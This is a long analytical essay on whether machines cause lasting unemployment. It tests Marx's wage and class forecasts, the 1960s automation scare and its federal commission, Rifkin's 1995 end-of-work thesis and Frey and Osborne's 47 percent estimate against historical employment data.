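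Even so, Marx was right that industrialists were doing very well. Crafts estimates that capital's share of national income rose from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860. But the landowners' share fell from 22 percent to 8.5 percent over the same period, so industrialists gained mostly at the expense of landowners.

### Machines, births and slow progress

Wages did stagnate for decades, but Marx may have been wrong about the cause. He blamed machinery and rejected the view of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who blamed the birth rate. Yet British population growth accelerated from about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent over the next fifty years. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could sustain population growth of just under 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. If the pre-industrial relationship between population and wages had held, the additional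 people alive by 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, wages rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820.

Allen tested both explanations in a mathematical model of the British economy. When he removed population growth but kept the new technology, the pause disappeared and wages roughly kept up with output. When he held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, there was no growth and no change in inequality. So the pause required both population growth and faster technical progress. But wages rose after 1860 even though the population kept growing just as fast, so neither Malthus nor Marx can explain the recovery.

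Allen argues that wages eventually rose because Britain accumulated enough capital. In his model, machines are a poor substitute for workers, and every additional worker needs equipment and a house. The inventions of the industrial revolution therefore made capital scarce, which raised profits. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits while workers saved almost nothing, so higher profits led to more investment. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain had enough capital to match its technology, and from then on productivity gains went into wages.

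Marx and Allen both argue that profits fund investment, but they disagree about how that investment affects workers. Marx thought it would buy machines that replace workers, refilling the reserve army of the unemployed. Allen argues that it gives workers capital to work with and eventually raises their wages. Britain after 1850 fits Marx's account poorly, because capital accumulated and machinery spread as he expected, yet real wages rose for half a century. Allen's account is also open to doubt, because he designed his model to reproduce a large fall in labor's share of income, and if Crafts is right, much of that fall never happened.

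The Economist instead attributes the stagnation to war and grain tariffs. Allen thinks such events were incidental, because his model reproduces the stagnation and the recovery without them.

Crafts adds a simpler reason for slow wage growth: there were few productivity gains to share. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but early engines burned so much coal that steam added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830. Steam had its largest effect in the third quarter of the 19th century, almost a hundred years after the patent. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only about 13 percent of workers in 1851.

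Some economists have used Allen's figures as a warning about AI. Carl Benedikt Frey, one of the two Oxford researchers behind the 47 percent estimate, did so in a 2019 book. Crafts replies that the period Allen studied is not a case of rapid labor-saving technology sharply cutting labor's share. If Crafts is right, the mixed-record argument loses its broadest example of harm. The false-alarm argument gains little, though, because productivity grew by less than half a percent a year, too slowly to show what rapid technological change would do.

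### The hand spinners

An index of average earnings mostly covers people who are still earning. Anyone whose work disappears altogether drops out of it, so it is a poor guide to what happened to the women who spun yarn at home.

In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 percent of the whole population. It was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. Nearly all spinners were women, who could fit the work around other tasks and earn money in months when there was no farm work. Machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and the spinning wheel went out of use.

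The mills did not make up for the loss. By the 1851 census, less than 1 percent of the population held the new factory jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have had to find other work.

Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so he used more than 200 written sources to find out whether they did. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770, recording what work there was in each place, and found work for women almost everywhere. Frederick Eden published a similar survey of the poor in 1797 and found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce. A royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, sent questions to parishes in 1832 and published replies from 1,563 of them in 1834. Of these parishes, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 percent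 reported seasonal work (some parishes reported both), and 14 percent reported none.

Comparing different places at different dates could mislead, so Schneider also compared only the places that appear in both Young's books and the replies to the commission. Around 1770 women were spinning in more than 40 percent of these places, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s none of the replies from these places mentioned spinning, and half of the places had little or irregular work for women.

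Schneider acknowledges that the replies can't be turned into an unemployment rate, because a parish that reported "little work" did not count the women who lacked it. The parishes that replied were roughly a tenth of those in England and Wales, and they may not have been typical. Women's work could also have become scarce for other reasons, such as rural population growth. Still, several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it, which is decent evidence about the cause, though not about the size of its effect.

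The spinners are the best case for Marx's reserve army. Machines took away the work of a large part of the population, and more than sixty years later new work had still not replaced it in many places. Handloom weavers suffered a similar loss, but after a boom. Cheap machine-spun yarn raised their numbers from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, as Crafts reports, and the power loom then cut them to 43,000 by 1850. Joel Mokyr and other historians doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment, and the spinners are a serious counterexample. Still, Schneider calls their case atypical because spinning employed so many people and the machines improved so much. Marx's law was supposed to hold for the whole working class, for as long as capital accumulated.

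### Did Marx mean only relative decline?

Sympathetic readers often respond to the wage figures by denying that Marx predicted falling wages. In *Property & Prophets*, Hunt (1995) complains that critics misrepresent the doctrine. In his reading, workers grow worse off even when their wages rise, because profits rise more and an ever finer division of labor makes work duller.

*Capital* supports this reading well. Marx writes there that the worker's lot must grow worse, "be his payment high or low", after listing injuries that mostly have nothing to do with pay, such as hateful toil and a despotic workplace. Earlier in the chapter, he compares a rise in wages to some slack in a golden chain and argues that better food and clothing no more free a wage worker than they free a slave.

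The *Manifesto* is harder to read as predicting only that workers' share of output would shrink. Marx and Engels argue there that the capitalist class is unfit to rule because it cannot guarantee its workers a living, and has to feed them instead of living off them. That argument requires workers to be actual paupers, which they would not be if their wages were rising, even if their share of output shrank.

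Marx also kept the claim about absolute poverty in *Capital*. In 1863 William Gladstone, then in charge of the national budget, told Parliament that the rich had been growing richer and the poor less poor. Marx replied that people who become slightly less poor while others become enormously rich are "relatively just as poor". He also addressed absolute poverty, saying that the cost of living had gone up by a fifth and then discussing the diets of the worst-paid workers and the number of paupers.

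Marx's pauper figures give his forecast little support. The official count for England rose 14 percent, from 851,369 in the mid-1850s to 971,433 in 1865. By his own figures, the population grew by about 12 percent between 1853 and 1864, and taxable profits by 50 percent. The *Manifesto* had predicted that pauperism would grow faster than both population and wealth, but it grew only slightly faster than population and much more slowly than wealth. Marx objected that the count was becoming less reliable, because people would sooner starve than enter a workhouse.

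On Hunt's reading of Marx, the relative claim is false if labor's share held steady or rose over a long period of capital accumulation. That happened in Britain between 1860 and 1900 on Allen's figures, and between 1800 and 1860 on Crafts's, so the forecast failed on this reading too. The fall in labor's share in many rich countries in recent decades fits the forecast better, but it began more than a century after Marx wrote.

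Hunt's point about dull work needs different evidence, such as hours, injuries and how much say people have over what they do. Hours have fallen a great deal since 1867, which counts against Marx. It is harder to establish whether work has become duller, because nobody measured dullness in 1867. A defender of Marx may choose any of these senses of "worse", but has to choose before looking at the results, because workers will always be worse off in some respect.

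### Did the middle classes shrink?

Marx's forecast of class polarization combines two predictions. He expected that small owners would go out of business and that all of them would become workers, leaving no class between workers and capitalists.

The prediction about small owners proved fairly accurate. Marx cited ten English counties where the number of farms under 100 acres fell from 31,583 to 26,597 between 1851 and 1861. In rich countries, most peasants and independent craftsmen have since disappeared, and the great majority of working people are now employees.

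Marx's prediction that nobody would be left between capitalists and workers was already failing before the *Manifesto* appeared. Crafts cites estimates by Allen that the number of lower-middle-class families in Britain grew from 253,000 in 1798 (8.6 percent of all families) to 649,000 in 1846 (15.4 percent), while the share of workers' families stayed at 61 percent. Crafts attributes this growth to the many new tasks the new economy created, a lot of which lower-middle-class people did.

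Marx's own material contains hints of this. He used the income tax returns for 1864 and 1865 to show that wealth was concentrating, but in his figures the number of people who paid tax on profits outside farming rose by nearly 8 percent in that year, while the population rose by 1 percent. One good year for trade could explain that increase by lifting more people over the tax threshold. In notebooks from the early 1860s, published after his death as *Theories of Surplus Value*, he criticized Ricardo for forgetting that the middle classes were constantly growing.

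Socialists took up the question in earnest in 1899, when Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who had been close to Engels, published *The Preconditions of Socialism*. Bernstein argued that the number of property owners was growing, absolutely and as a share of the population. In Prussia, the number of people with incomes above about 3,000 marks had risen more than sevenfold since 1854, while the population had doubled. Companies were getting larger, as Marx had expected, but were also selling shares to thousands of people. Many small farms and workshops were surviving. Bernstein concluded that socialists should stop waiting for capitalism to collapse and work for reforms.

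Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of Bernstein's party, replied the same year. He said that more high incomes did not show that there were more independent owners, and that small shareholders controlled nothing. He added that many of the surviving small firms depended on large ones or worked in trades that large firms had not yet entered. He admitted that a new middle class of educated employees was growing, but expected competition to push them down into the working class. On wages he said, as Hunt would a century later, that Marx meant social rather than physical misery.

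Much of this dispute depends on how to classify salaried employees. In a note to the *Manifesto*, Engels defined the proletariat as people who own no means of production and must sell their labor power to live. By that definition, office managers, hospital surgeons, and most other people in rich countries are proletarians, and Marx was nearly right. But he expected two hostile camps, and cleaners and surgeons are unlikely to join the same one.

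The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright, himself a Marxist, looked for a definition that would make the forecast testable. He counted as workers only employees who have no authority over others and little control over their own work. In *Proletarianization in the Changing American Class Structure* (1982), he and Joachim Singelmann studied the 1960s and separated changes in the size of the working class within industries from changes caused by jobs moving between industries. They found that the working class was growing within industries, as Marx would have expected. This growth was hidden because jobs were moving from industries with a large share of workers, such as textiles, to industries with a smaller share, such as health care. They expected the growth to become visible once this movement slowed.

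Wright and Bill Martin tested that expectation in *The Transformation of the American Class Structure, 1960–1980* (1987) and found that it was wrong. In the 1970s the working class shrank faster than before, and managers and experts became more numerous within industries as well as across them. Wright and Martin accepted that these results fitted traditional Marxism less well than theories of post-industrial society, which predicted that skilled and managerial work would spread. They suggested that American companies might have moved working-class jobs abroad, so that one would have to look for polarization in the world economy rather than in a single country. This may be true, but they proposed it only after the forecast had failed for the United States, and it can't be tested with American data.

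## The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans who feared automation in the early 1960s could begin to check whether they were right within a few years, much sooner than readers of Marx, who had to wait decades. The evidence came from unemployment figures that both sides of the argument had been watching.

### What set off the alarm

When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3 percent of the American labor force was unemployed. The rate then rose in each recession and fell back less far in each recovery. It was 5.0 percent in June 1959 and 7.1 percent in May 1961, just after a ten-month recession, according to Conversable Economist. In February 1961, TIME magazine reported in "The Automation Jobless" that many labor experts put much of the blame on machines. They also worried about where new jobs would come from, because the new industries had little use for unskilled workers and automation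 was starting to reach offices, where employment had been growing.

Journalists had real machines to point to. In 1961 General Motors installed an early industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey, where it picked red-hot door handles off a line and dropped them into cooling liquid (The American Interest). In 1963 Life magazine photographed the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool controlled by punched paper tape, with the 18 workers it could replace. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst 2013) quotes a union official at a plant that had one, who expected 60 percent of his members to lose their jobs unless the working week got shorter. According to *Statues of Daedalus* (Harrington 1965), ten men could make as many car engine blocks in 1964 as 400 men had ten years earlier.

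But there were only 180 Milwaukee-Matics in the country when Life took its picture, and only about 16,000 computers by the mid-1960s. Few companies bought the Unimate, because it was expensive and unproven and workers were easy to hire.

At a press conference on 14 February 1962, a reporter cited a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced 1.8 million jobholders a year. President Kennedy replied that the country had to find 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years, and that "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties" was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men (Kennedy 1962, *The President's News Conference*). He also said that a growing economy could absorb the 1.8 million, even if industries such as steel and coal had trouble. These figures are inconsistent, because 25,000 jobs a week is only 1.3 million a year, too few for the people whom machines were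 supposedly displacing, even before counting young people looking for a first job. John Diebold, a consultant who did much to popularize the word "automation", regularly complained that nobody had hard facts about how far it had spread.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent its memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March 1964. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and production, and the committee wrote mostly about production.

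"The Triple Revolution" bases its argument on the fact that most people can buy things only because they have a job. When a machine replaces a worker, the goods still get made, but the worker loses his wage and has to live on unemployment insurance or relief. He buys less, so firms produce less and lay off other workers. The paper expected cybernation, or computer-run machinery, to make output potentially unlimited while needing little human help. The problem would therefore get worse until society found some way other than wages to share out what the machines produced.

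The committee cited growth in output per hour of work of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. It said that a durable machine might cost only a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced, and that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. The committee foresaw no significant job creation in the private sector in the coming years if cybernation spread to services, as many experts expected. It added that military and space spending employed 6 to 8 million people directly and at least as many indirectly, and that unemployment would be several times higher without this spending.

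The committee's memorandum mixes two explanations of unemployment. One is that people without wages cannot buy what machines make. The other, which the committee called the underlying cause, is that machines were improving too fast for many people to keep up. If the first is right, the government can create jobs by spending more or taxing less, but if the second is right, those jobs will go to skilled people and the rest will stay unemployed.

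The committee proposed giving every person and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of the existing patchwork of welfare payments. It wanted to encourage cybernation because it believed machines could now support everyone in comfort. For each year of the transition, it proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers, spending at least $2 billion on public works, and building up to a million low-cost homes.

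Two of the signers, the consulting economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, disagreed with this last part. They argued in a footnote that machines would fill any new openings in conventional work, so programs to create jobs belonged to the old economy. Their argument is close to the modern worry about general AI.

An assistant to Johnson replied two weeks later, thanking the committee and pointing out that the president had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The committee had already written that such measures seemed bound to fall short.

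### What the commission found

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964 and asked it to assess the pace of technological change, describe the effects on jobs over the next ten years, and recommend what governments should do. Its fourteen members included union leaders, the head of IBM, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

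The commission measured technological change by output per man-hour, which is the amount of goods and services produced divided by the hours worked to produce them. This is an indirect measure, because better schooling and more equipment also raise it. Still, if machines were about to make most workers unnecessary, output per man-hour should have been rising very fast. In the private economy it had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. At 2 percent, output per man-hour doubles in 36 years, and at 3 percent it doubles in about 24. Much of the acceleration came from farming, and outside agriculture growth had risen only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent a year.

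The commission concluded that progress had sped up but without a sharp break, and that a break was unlikely in the next decade. The committee's 3.5 percent figure came from only three years, mostly during a recovery from recession, so the commission's eighteen-year trend is the better guide. The union leaders on the commission signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency, given that the trend rate had risen by more than half.

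The commission began by working out how fast output had to grow to keep unemployment from rising. Output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labor force combined, less any fall in average hours. For the coming years the commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while hours had been falling by 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year. Output therefore had to grow by a little over 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. From 1953 to 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment had risen. Unemployment fell after 1960, when output grew by about 4.5 percent a year.

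The commission concluded from this that weak demand was to blame, and that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The arithmetic alone can't show this because, as the commission admitted, slower productivity growth would also have kept unemployment down. The commission rejected that course as disastrous for living standards. It still needed evidence that unemployment falls when demand rises even as machines keep improving, and it believed the past two years had supplied it. By the commission's figures, unemployment fell from 5.1 percent when Congress passed the act to 4.0 percent as the report was being finished. Conversable Economist gives 5.0 percent for August 1964 and 3.8 percent for February 1966.

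The commission forecast 88.7 million jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. It expected the number of unskilled laborers to stay about the same and the number of professional and technical workers to grow by 54 percent. It warned that if black and other nonwhite workers kept only their existing share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. It based the jobs total on 3 percent unemployment because it took for granted that the government would not let demand grow slowly again. A severe recession in 1973 and 1974 proved that assumption wrong, so the total is a weak test of what the commission believed about machines.

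The commission recommended more than its calm diagnosis might suggest. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs at a cost of $2 billion. It estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and similar services could use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills. It also called for fourteen years of free public education and a national computer system to match people with jobs, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which families below a certain income receive money from the treasury instead of paying tax. Like the committee, the commission wanted a floor under incomes, but mainly for people who could not work or could not earn enough, because it thought that nearly everyone else could and should earn a living.

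### Skills or demand

Economists had been arguing about the same question since the late 1950s. Structuralists held that machines had changed the kinds of work on offer, so many unemployed people lacked the skills for the jobs that remained. Expansionists held that firms were not selling enough to hire everybody. An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books pointed out that the structuralists were an odd alliance that included some conservatives and some radicals. These conservatives liked the theory because it meant the government only had to retrain people, not run deficits, while the radicals liked it because it meant ordinary economic policy could not save the system.

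Robert Heilbroner, an economist who had signed the memorandum, took the argument further in 1965. He wrote that machines had already transformed farming and manufacturing and were now starting to take over office workers' sorting, filing, checking and calculating. As machines took over more tasks, he argued, human labor would gradually become redundant. If so, retraining would not help much either, because machines would come to do the new jobs too.

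Nobody disputed that people with little education were the most likely to be out of work. Structuralists took this as evidence for their view, but the commission showed that weak demand would produce the same pattern. It compared the labor market to a queue, with the applicants employers find most attractive at the front. When demand is weak, employers stop hiring early, which leaves people with little schooling at the back, along with people passed over because of their race or age. A firm with many applicants may ask for a high school diploma even if the job doesn't require one. By 1965, 57.5 percent of workers had finished high school, up from 43.3 percent in 1952, so those who hadn't were further back in the queue, regardless of how machines had changed the jobs.

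Solow tested the theories by looking at how unemployment was distributed. He reasoned that if machines were causing a mismatch, unemployment should have become more uneven, with some regions falling behind and the unskilled taking a growing share of the losses. In his 1964 lectures, he found no increase in regional differences between 1950 and 1960. The distribution of unemployment among occupations and industries had not changed either.

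A large tax cut in early 1964 provided another test. On the structuralist theory, extra spending should have created openings for skilled workers while leaving the unskilled where they were. The commission reported what happened to unemployment in 1965:

| Schooling | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College graduates | 1.5% | 1.4% |

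Unemployment fell most among people with the least schooling, both in percentage points and proportionally. Their rate fell by more than a fifth, compared with about a fifteenth for graduates. Employment rose by about 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, well above the average increase for the early 1960s. The national rate therefore did not fall merely because discouraged people stopped looking for work, which was the committee's objection to the official figures.

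The American Interest credits the Vietnam War for the fall in unemployment from 7.1 percent to 3.4 percent. This explanation gives the structuralists only limited support, because military orders are also a form of demand. If machines had really made unskilled people unemployable, no amount of spending would have got them hired. The essay of 1965 quotes an economist who asked whether anyone believed there would still be unemployment if the country fought another war like the one in Korea. The draft complicates this argument because it took young men, many of whom had trouble finding work, out of the civilian labor force. But more than half of the fall had happened by August 1964, before the United States sent combat units to Vietnam.

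The war weakens the expansionists' claims about peacetime. Bell said that any modern government willing to use its powers to tax and spend could easily achieve full employment, even without war. The committee had said that military spending was holding unemployment down. An unemployment rate of 3.4 percent during a war doesn't settle which of them was right. The low rate makes it hard to believe that machines had left the unskilled unemployable in 1964, but it doesn't show that a government at peace would have spent enough to employ them.

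The structuralists' case looks stronger over a longer period. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that median earnings for men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for those without a high school diploma. The share of men outside the labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, though some had retired early. Akst blames some combination of trade and technology, along with more competition for jobs and the recession that began in 2007. The committee had worried about people like these, but it thought in 1964 that machines alone were already creating a permanent jobless class, whereas these losses built up over forty years and had several causes.

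### Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, expected more of machines than the committee did and worried less about jobs. In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, he made strong claims about thinking machines (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). In *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". The American Interest dates this sentence to 1956, but AGIRecord's entry *Herbert A. Simon* traces it to the 1965 book.

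The forecast had a date and a clear standard, and it was wrong. In 1985 no machine could do more than a small part of the work people did for a living.

Simon nevertheless expected people to keep their jobs. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, after Heilbroner had reviewed the book there, he wrote that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing but not out of the labor market as a whole. After half a century of technological advance at nearly the current pace, unemployment was below 4 percent and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have work.

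Unemployment stayed low for the rest of the decade, so Simon's economic forecast looks much better than his technical one. But his evidence for it came from fifty years in which machines did some kinds of work and people did the rest, and he expected that division to end by 1985. Perhaps people would have kept their jobs even then, for example because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. Simon could not have learned this from the unemployment rate of 1966, because machines could not yet do the rest of the work. He was right about jobs, but the machines he predicted did not arrive, so that forecast was never really tested.

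Simon's disagreement with Heilbroner about spending is unsettled for a similar reason. Heilbroner thought that even if displaced workers could all become psychiatrists or artists, the limit on what people wanted to buy would also limit the number of paid jobs. Simon had projected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, in 1960s dollars. Heilbroner extended this growth to $224,000 after a century and could not imagine anyone spending that much unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that he had great respect for people's ability to find reasonable ways to spend such sums, given a little warning.

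Akst thinks Simon won this exchange. But he also notes that $28,000 was worth more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars, and that Simon, like everyone else at the time, did not foresee that middle-class incomes would stagnate. As a result, Americans never became rich enough to show whether Heilbroner's limit exists.

### What the episode tested

The committee wrongly thought that the machines it feared were already coming into use. The 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books cites a Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries. The department saw no likelihood of computerization over the next decade in sixteen of them, and in six more only the offices could use computers. In the other fourteen, computers might control production, but eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized.

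Even where computers had arrived, they had displaced few people. A survey of ten federal agencies, among the heaviest users, found that computers had displaced 1,628 of their 1,325,000 employees over three years. No more than 2 percent of those 1,628 lost their jobs altogether. The government was growing, so it found other work for the rest. The essay acknowledges that displaced workers would have fared worse in a shrinking industry, and that typesetters in the printing trade faced the end of their craft.

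The committee also expected productivity to grow even faster than 3.5 percent a year, but growth slowed in the 1970s. Theobald and Boggs were wrong about the 1960s too, because people, not machines, filled the jobs that opened up after the tax cut. These errors of fact and timing should make anyone careful about predicting a revolution from a few impressive factories and three good years of productivity figures. But they leave open what the machines the committee imagined would have done to employment, and Ford relies on that open question when he defends the memorandum as merely premature.

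Congress had asked the commission about the next ten years, and the commission said it had not tried to deal with the distant future. Its studies suggested that a major discovery could take 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Any technology that would matter much by 1975 was therefore probably already recognizable in 1966. By the same reckoning, even if Simon's machines had appeared on schedule in 1985, they might not have had a large effect until about 2004.

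A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 thought the commission's report had avoided the hardest question, and illustrated this with a fable about horses. The United States had some 20 million horses in 1910, and working horses had been getting shorter hours since 1890. A commission of horses in 1907 could have looked back on steady growth in employment and in oats per horse, and advised the government to keep up demand. When trucks and tractors came, farm output per horse would have soared as the horses lost their jobs, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved them. The reviewer added that a horse that owned shares or land would have done very well.

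The reviewer argued that raising demand puts people back to work only as long as employers have a reason to hire a person rather than a machine, but did not claim that machines were about to displace people as they had displaced horses. Beyond that point, the question becomes how to divide income between those who own the machines and those who have only their labor to sell. The reviewer expected the answer to depend increasingly on political influence and votes, which horses never had, rather than on markets.

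## The end-of-work forecasts of the 1990s and 2010s

In 1995 Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum three decades earlier, recommended a new book on the same problem, Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work*. A page about the book from Rifkin's foundation, FOET, prints Heilbroner's recommendation and one from Leontief, who complained that most economists were reluctant to discuss the subject. The book can now be checked against three decades of employment figures.

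### Rifkin's forecast

Rifkin condensed his argument into an article for the magazine Mother Jones, which Elon University quotes in a database of predictions. He wrote that as many as 90 million jobs in an American labor force of 124 million, or 73 percent, were "potentially vulnerable" to automation. The occupations he thought "destined for virtual extinction" included those of factory workers, middle managers, secretaries and other office staff, telephone operators, bank tellers, salesclerks, wholesalers and librarians.

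A job can be vulnerable for decades without disappearing, so job counts cannot refute the figure of 90 million. But an occupation that is dying out has to shrink, and Rifkin also expected the total number of jobs to fall. FOET describes the book's thesis as a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs".

Rifkin knew that earlier machinery had not had this effect. In a passage that George Caffentzis (1999) quotes in *The End of Work or the Renaissance of Slavery?*, he wrote that growing factories had taken in many of the people whom machines pushed off the farms, and that growing services did the same for blue-collar workers when automation reached the factories. By the 1990s, he argued, computers were cutting jobs in all three sectors at once, and he saw no significant new sector to absorb the millions who would lose their jobs. He didn't expect new products to help much, because companies would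 make them in "near-workerless factories" (quoted by Elon University).

He expected Americans to split over the coming century into an "information elite" and a growing number of permanently displaced workers, according to a 1995 newspaper interview in Elon University's database. He thought retraining people for jobs that would not exist was a delusion. His remedies included a 30-hour week, tax credits for volunteers, and a larger "third sector" of community and nonprofit work.

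### The occupations he named

Part of the list has held up well. Michael Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, published in its *Monthly Labor Review*, follows 669 American occupations from 1999 to 2018. These are some of the clerical ones:

| Occupation | Jobs in 1999 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 50,820 | 5,160 | −90% |
| Word processors and typists | 271,310 | 53,130 | −80% |
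| Switchboard operators | 248,570 | 71,600 | −71% |
| Data entry keyers | 520,220 | 174,930 | −66% |
| File clerks | 266,890 | 110,020 | −59% |

"Virtual extinction" fairly describes what happened to telephone operators, and typists have declined almost as much. But these five occupations lost only about 940,000 jobs in total, while the 669 occupations together gained 19 million.

Rifkin was wrong about salesclerks. The number of retail salespersons grew from 3.7 million in 1999 to 4.2 million in 2009. A broader count, which includes the self-employed, stayed at about 4.5 million from 2008 to 2018. There were roughly 140,000 librarians in both the late 1990s and the early 2020s. The number of secretaries has fallen, but more than three million people still work as secretaries or administrative assistants. Government statisticians do not count middle managers separately, but the total number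 of managers has grown.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on when it is judged. The number of bank tellers rose from about half a million in the late 1990s to about 600,000 in 2007, when Rifkin's forecast would have looked plainly wrong. By 2023 the number had fallen to around 350,000.

The total number of jobs matters more to his thesis than any single occupation. About 125 million Americans had jobs in 1995, so his "labor force of 124 million" was roughly the number of people at work. By 2024, that number was 161 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32*, which counts jobs rather than people, implies a total of about 164 million in 2022 and forecasts 169.1 million for 2032.

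The population grew too, so the employment-to-population ratio is a better test. These are annual averages from the government's household survey:

| Share of people with a job | 1995 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 62.9% | 64.4% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 79.7% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 80.7% |

The share of all adults with jobs is almost three percentage points lower than when Rifkin wrote, mostly because baby boomers have been retiring. Among people aged 25 to 54, it is a point higher. Rifkin's forecast did have some support during the slow recovery from the recession of 2007 to 2009.

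Rifkin returned to the subject in 2014, in the middle of that recovery. He still expected automation to eliminate jobs in the market economy, but he was more cheerful about it. In *The End of Work, Revisited*, published in strategy+business, he pointed out that the revenues of American nonprofits had grown by 41 percent after inflation between 2000 and 2010, while the economy grew by 16 percent. Nonprofits had also added jobs during the recession as private firms cut them. This is decent evidence that nonprofits can grow, as he had hoped, but it doesn't show that the rest of the economy was running out of work. Private employers added more than 15 million jobs over the next ten years.

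### A Marxist objection

Caffentzis, a Marxist philosopher, criticized Rifkin from the left while the American economy was still booming. He thought Rifkin was wrong to describe workers as moving from farms to factories and then to services. In 18th-century England, for example, household servants on large estates also worked as craftsmen and farmhands, and small farmers made goods at home for merchants. Caffentzis counted six possible moves among farming, industry and services and found all of them in the history of capitalism, including moves from the factory back to the land. The direction of these moves depended on struggles between workers and employers as well as on machines.

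He also objected to the idea that services were the last stage. Statisticians use "services" for nearly everything that is neither farming nor manufacturing, and a standard definition covers any change that one person makes to another person or to an object. New kinds of work therefore usually count as services, so Rifkin could fail to find a fourth sector even as new work appeared in the third. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, reports that health care, for example, grew from 2 percent of American consumer spending in 1929 to 16 percent today.

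This is a strong reply to the claim that workers have nowhere left to go, but it is weaker as a guarantee, because the definition doesn't cover whether a person or a machine will perform the service, or what the work will pay.

Caffentzis's main argument comes from Marx's theory of profit, in which profit exists because workers add more value in a day than they receive in wages, while a machine passes on only its own cost. A firm that automates can undersell its rivals and gain at their expense. But *"End of work" literature* (2010), a Marginal Utility blog post on the essay, explains that each worker whom a machine permanently replaces reduces the total profit available to capitalists as a class. Suppose that 100 workers each add ten hours of value a day and receive wages worth five. The surplus is 500 hours. If machines replace 50 of them and nobody else hires those 50, the surplus falls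 to 250. Capitalists therefore have to keep finding people to employ, even as they get rid of troublesome workers in particular industries.

Caffentzis thought the danger was more work on worse terms, which is why his title mentions slavery. He argued that writers on the end of work had confused work with formal jobs and so overlooked housework, off-the-books work, and forced labor in prisons and elsewhere. He noted that full-time weekly pay in American manufacturing had fallen by almost 20 percent after inflation while hours had risen.

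Caffentzis was right that employment would not collapse, and his expectation of plentiful but badly paid work fits the experience of many Americans better than Rifkin's forecast. His reasoning is much less secure because it requires the labor theory of value, which most economists reject. In ordinary accounting, a company with no employees can make a profit as long as its customers pay more than its costs. If Caffentzis's theory is wrong on this point, the employment figures show only that capitalists have needed workers so far.

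### Where the 47 percent came from

Rifkin's successors decided more systematically which jobs were exposed. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to computers. They started from a government database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers hand-labeled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. For each, they judged whether the most advanced computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks, given enough data.

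To extend these judgments to the rest, they chose nine characteristics that they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion, and caring for others. They trained a statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier to predict the 70 labels from these characteristics, then used it to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated. Telemarketers scored 0.99 and surgeons less than 0.01.

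Finally, Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into groups by probability. The high-risk group, with probabilities above 0.7, accounted for about 47 percent of American employment. That result depends partly on where they set the cutoff. Everyone working in an occupation with a probability of 0.72 counts toward the 47 percent, but no one in an occupation with a probability of 0.68 does.

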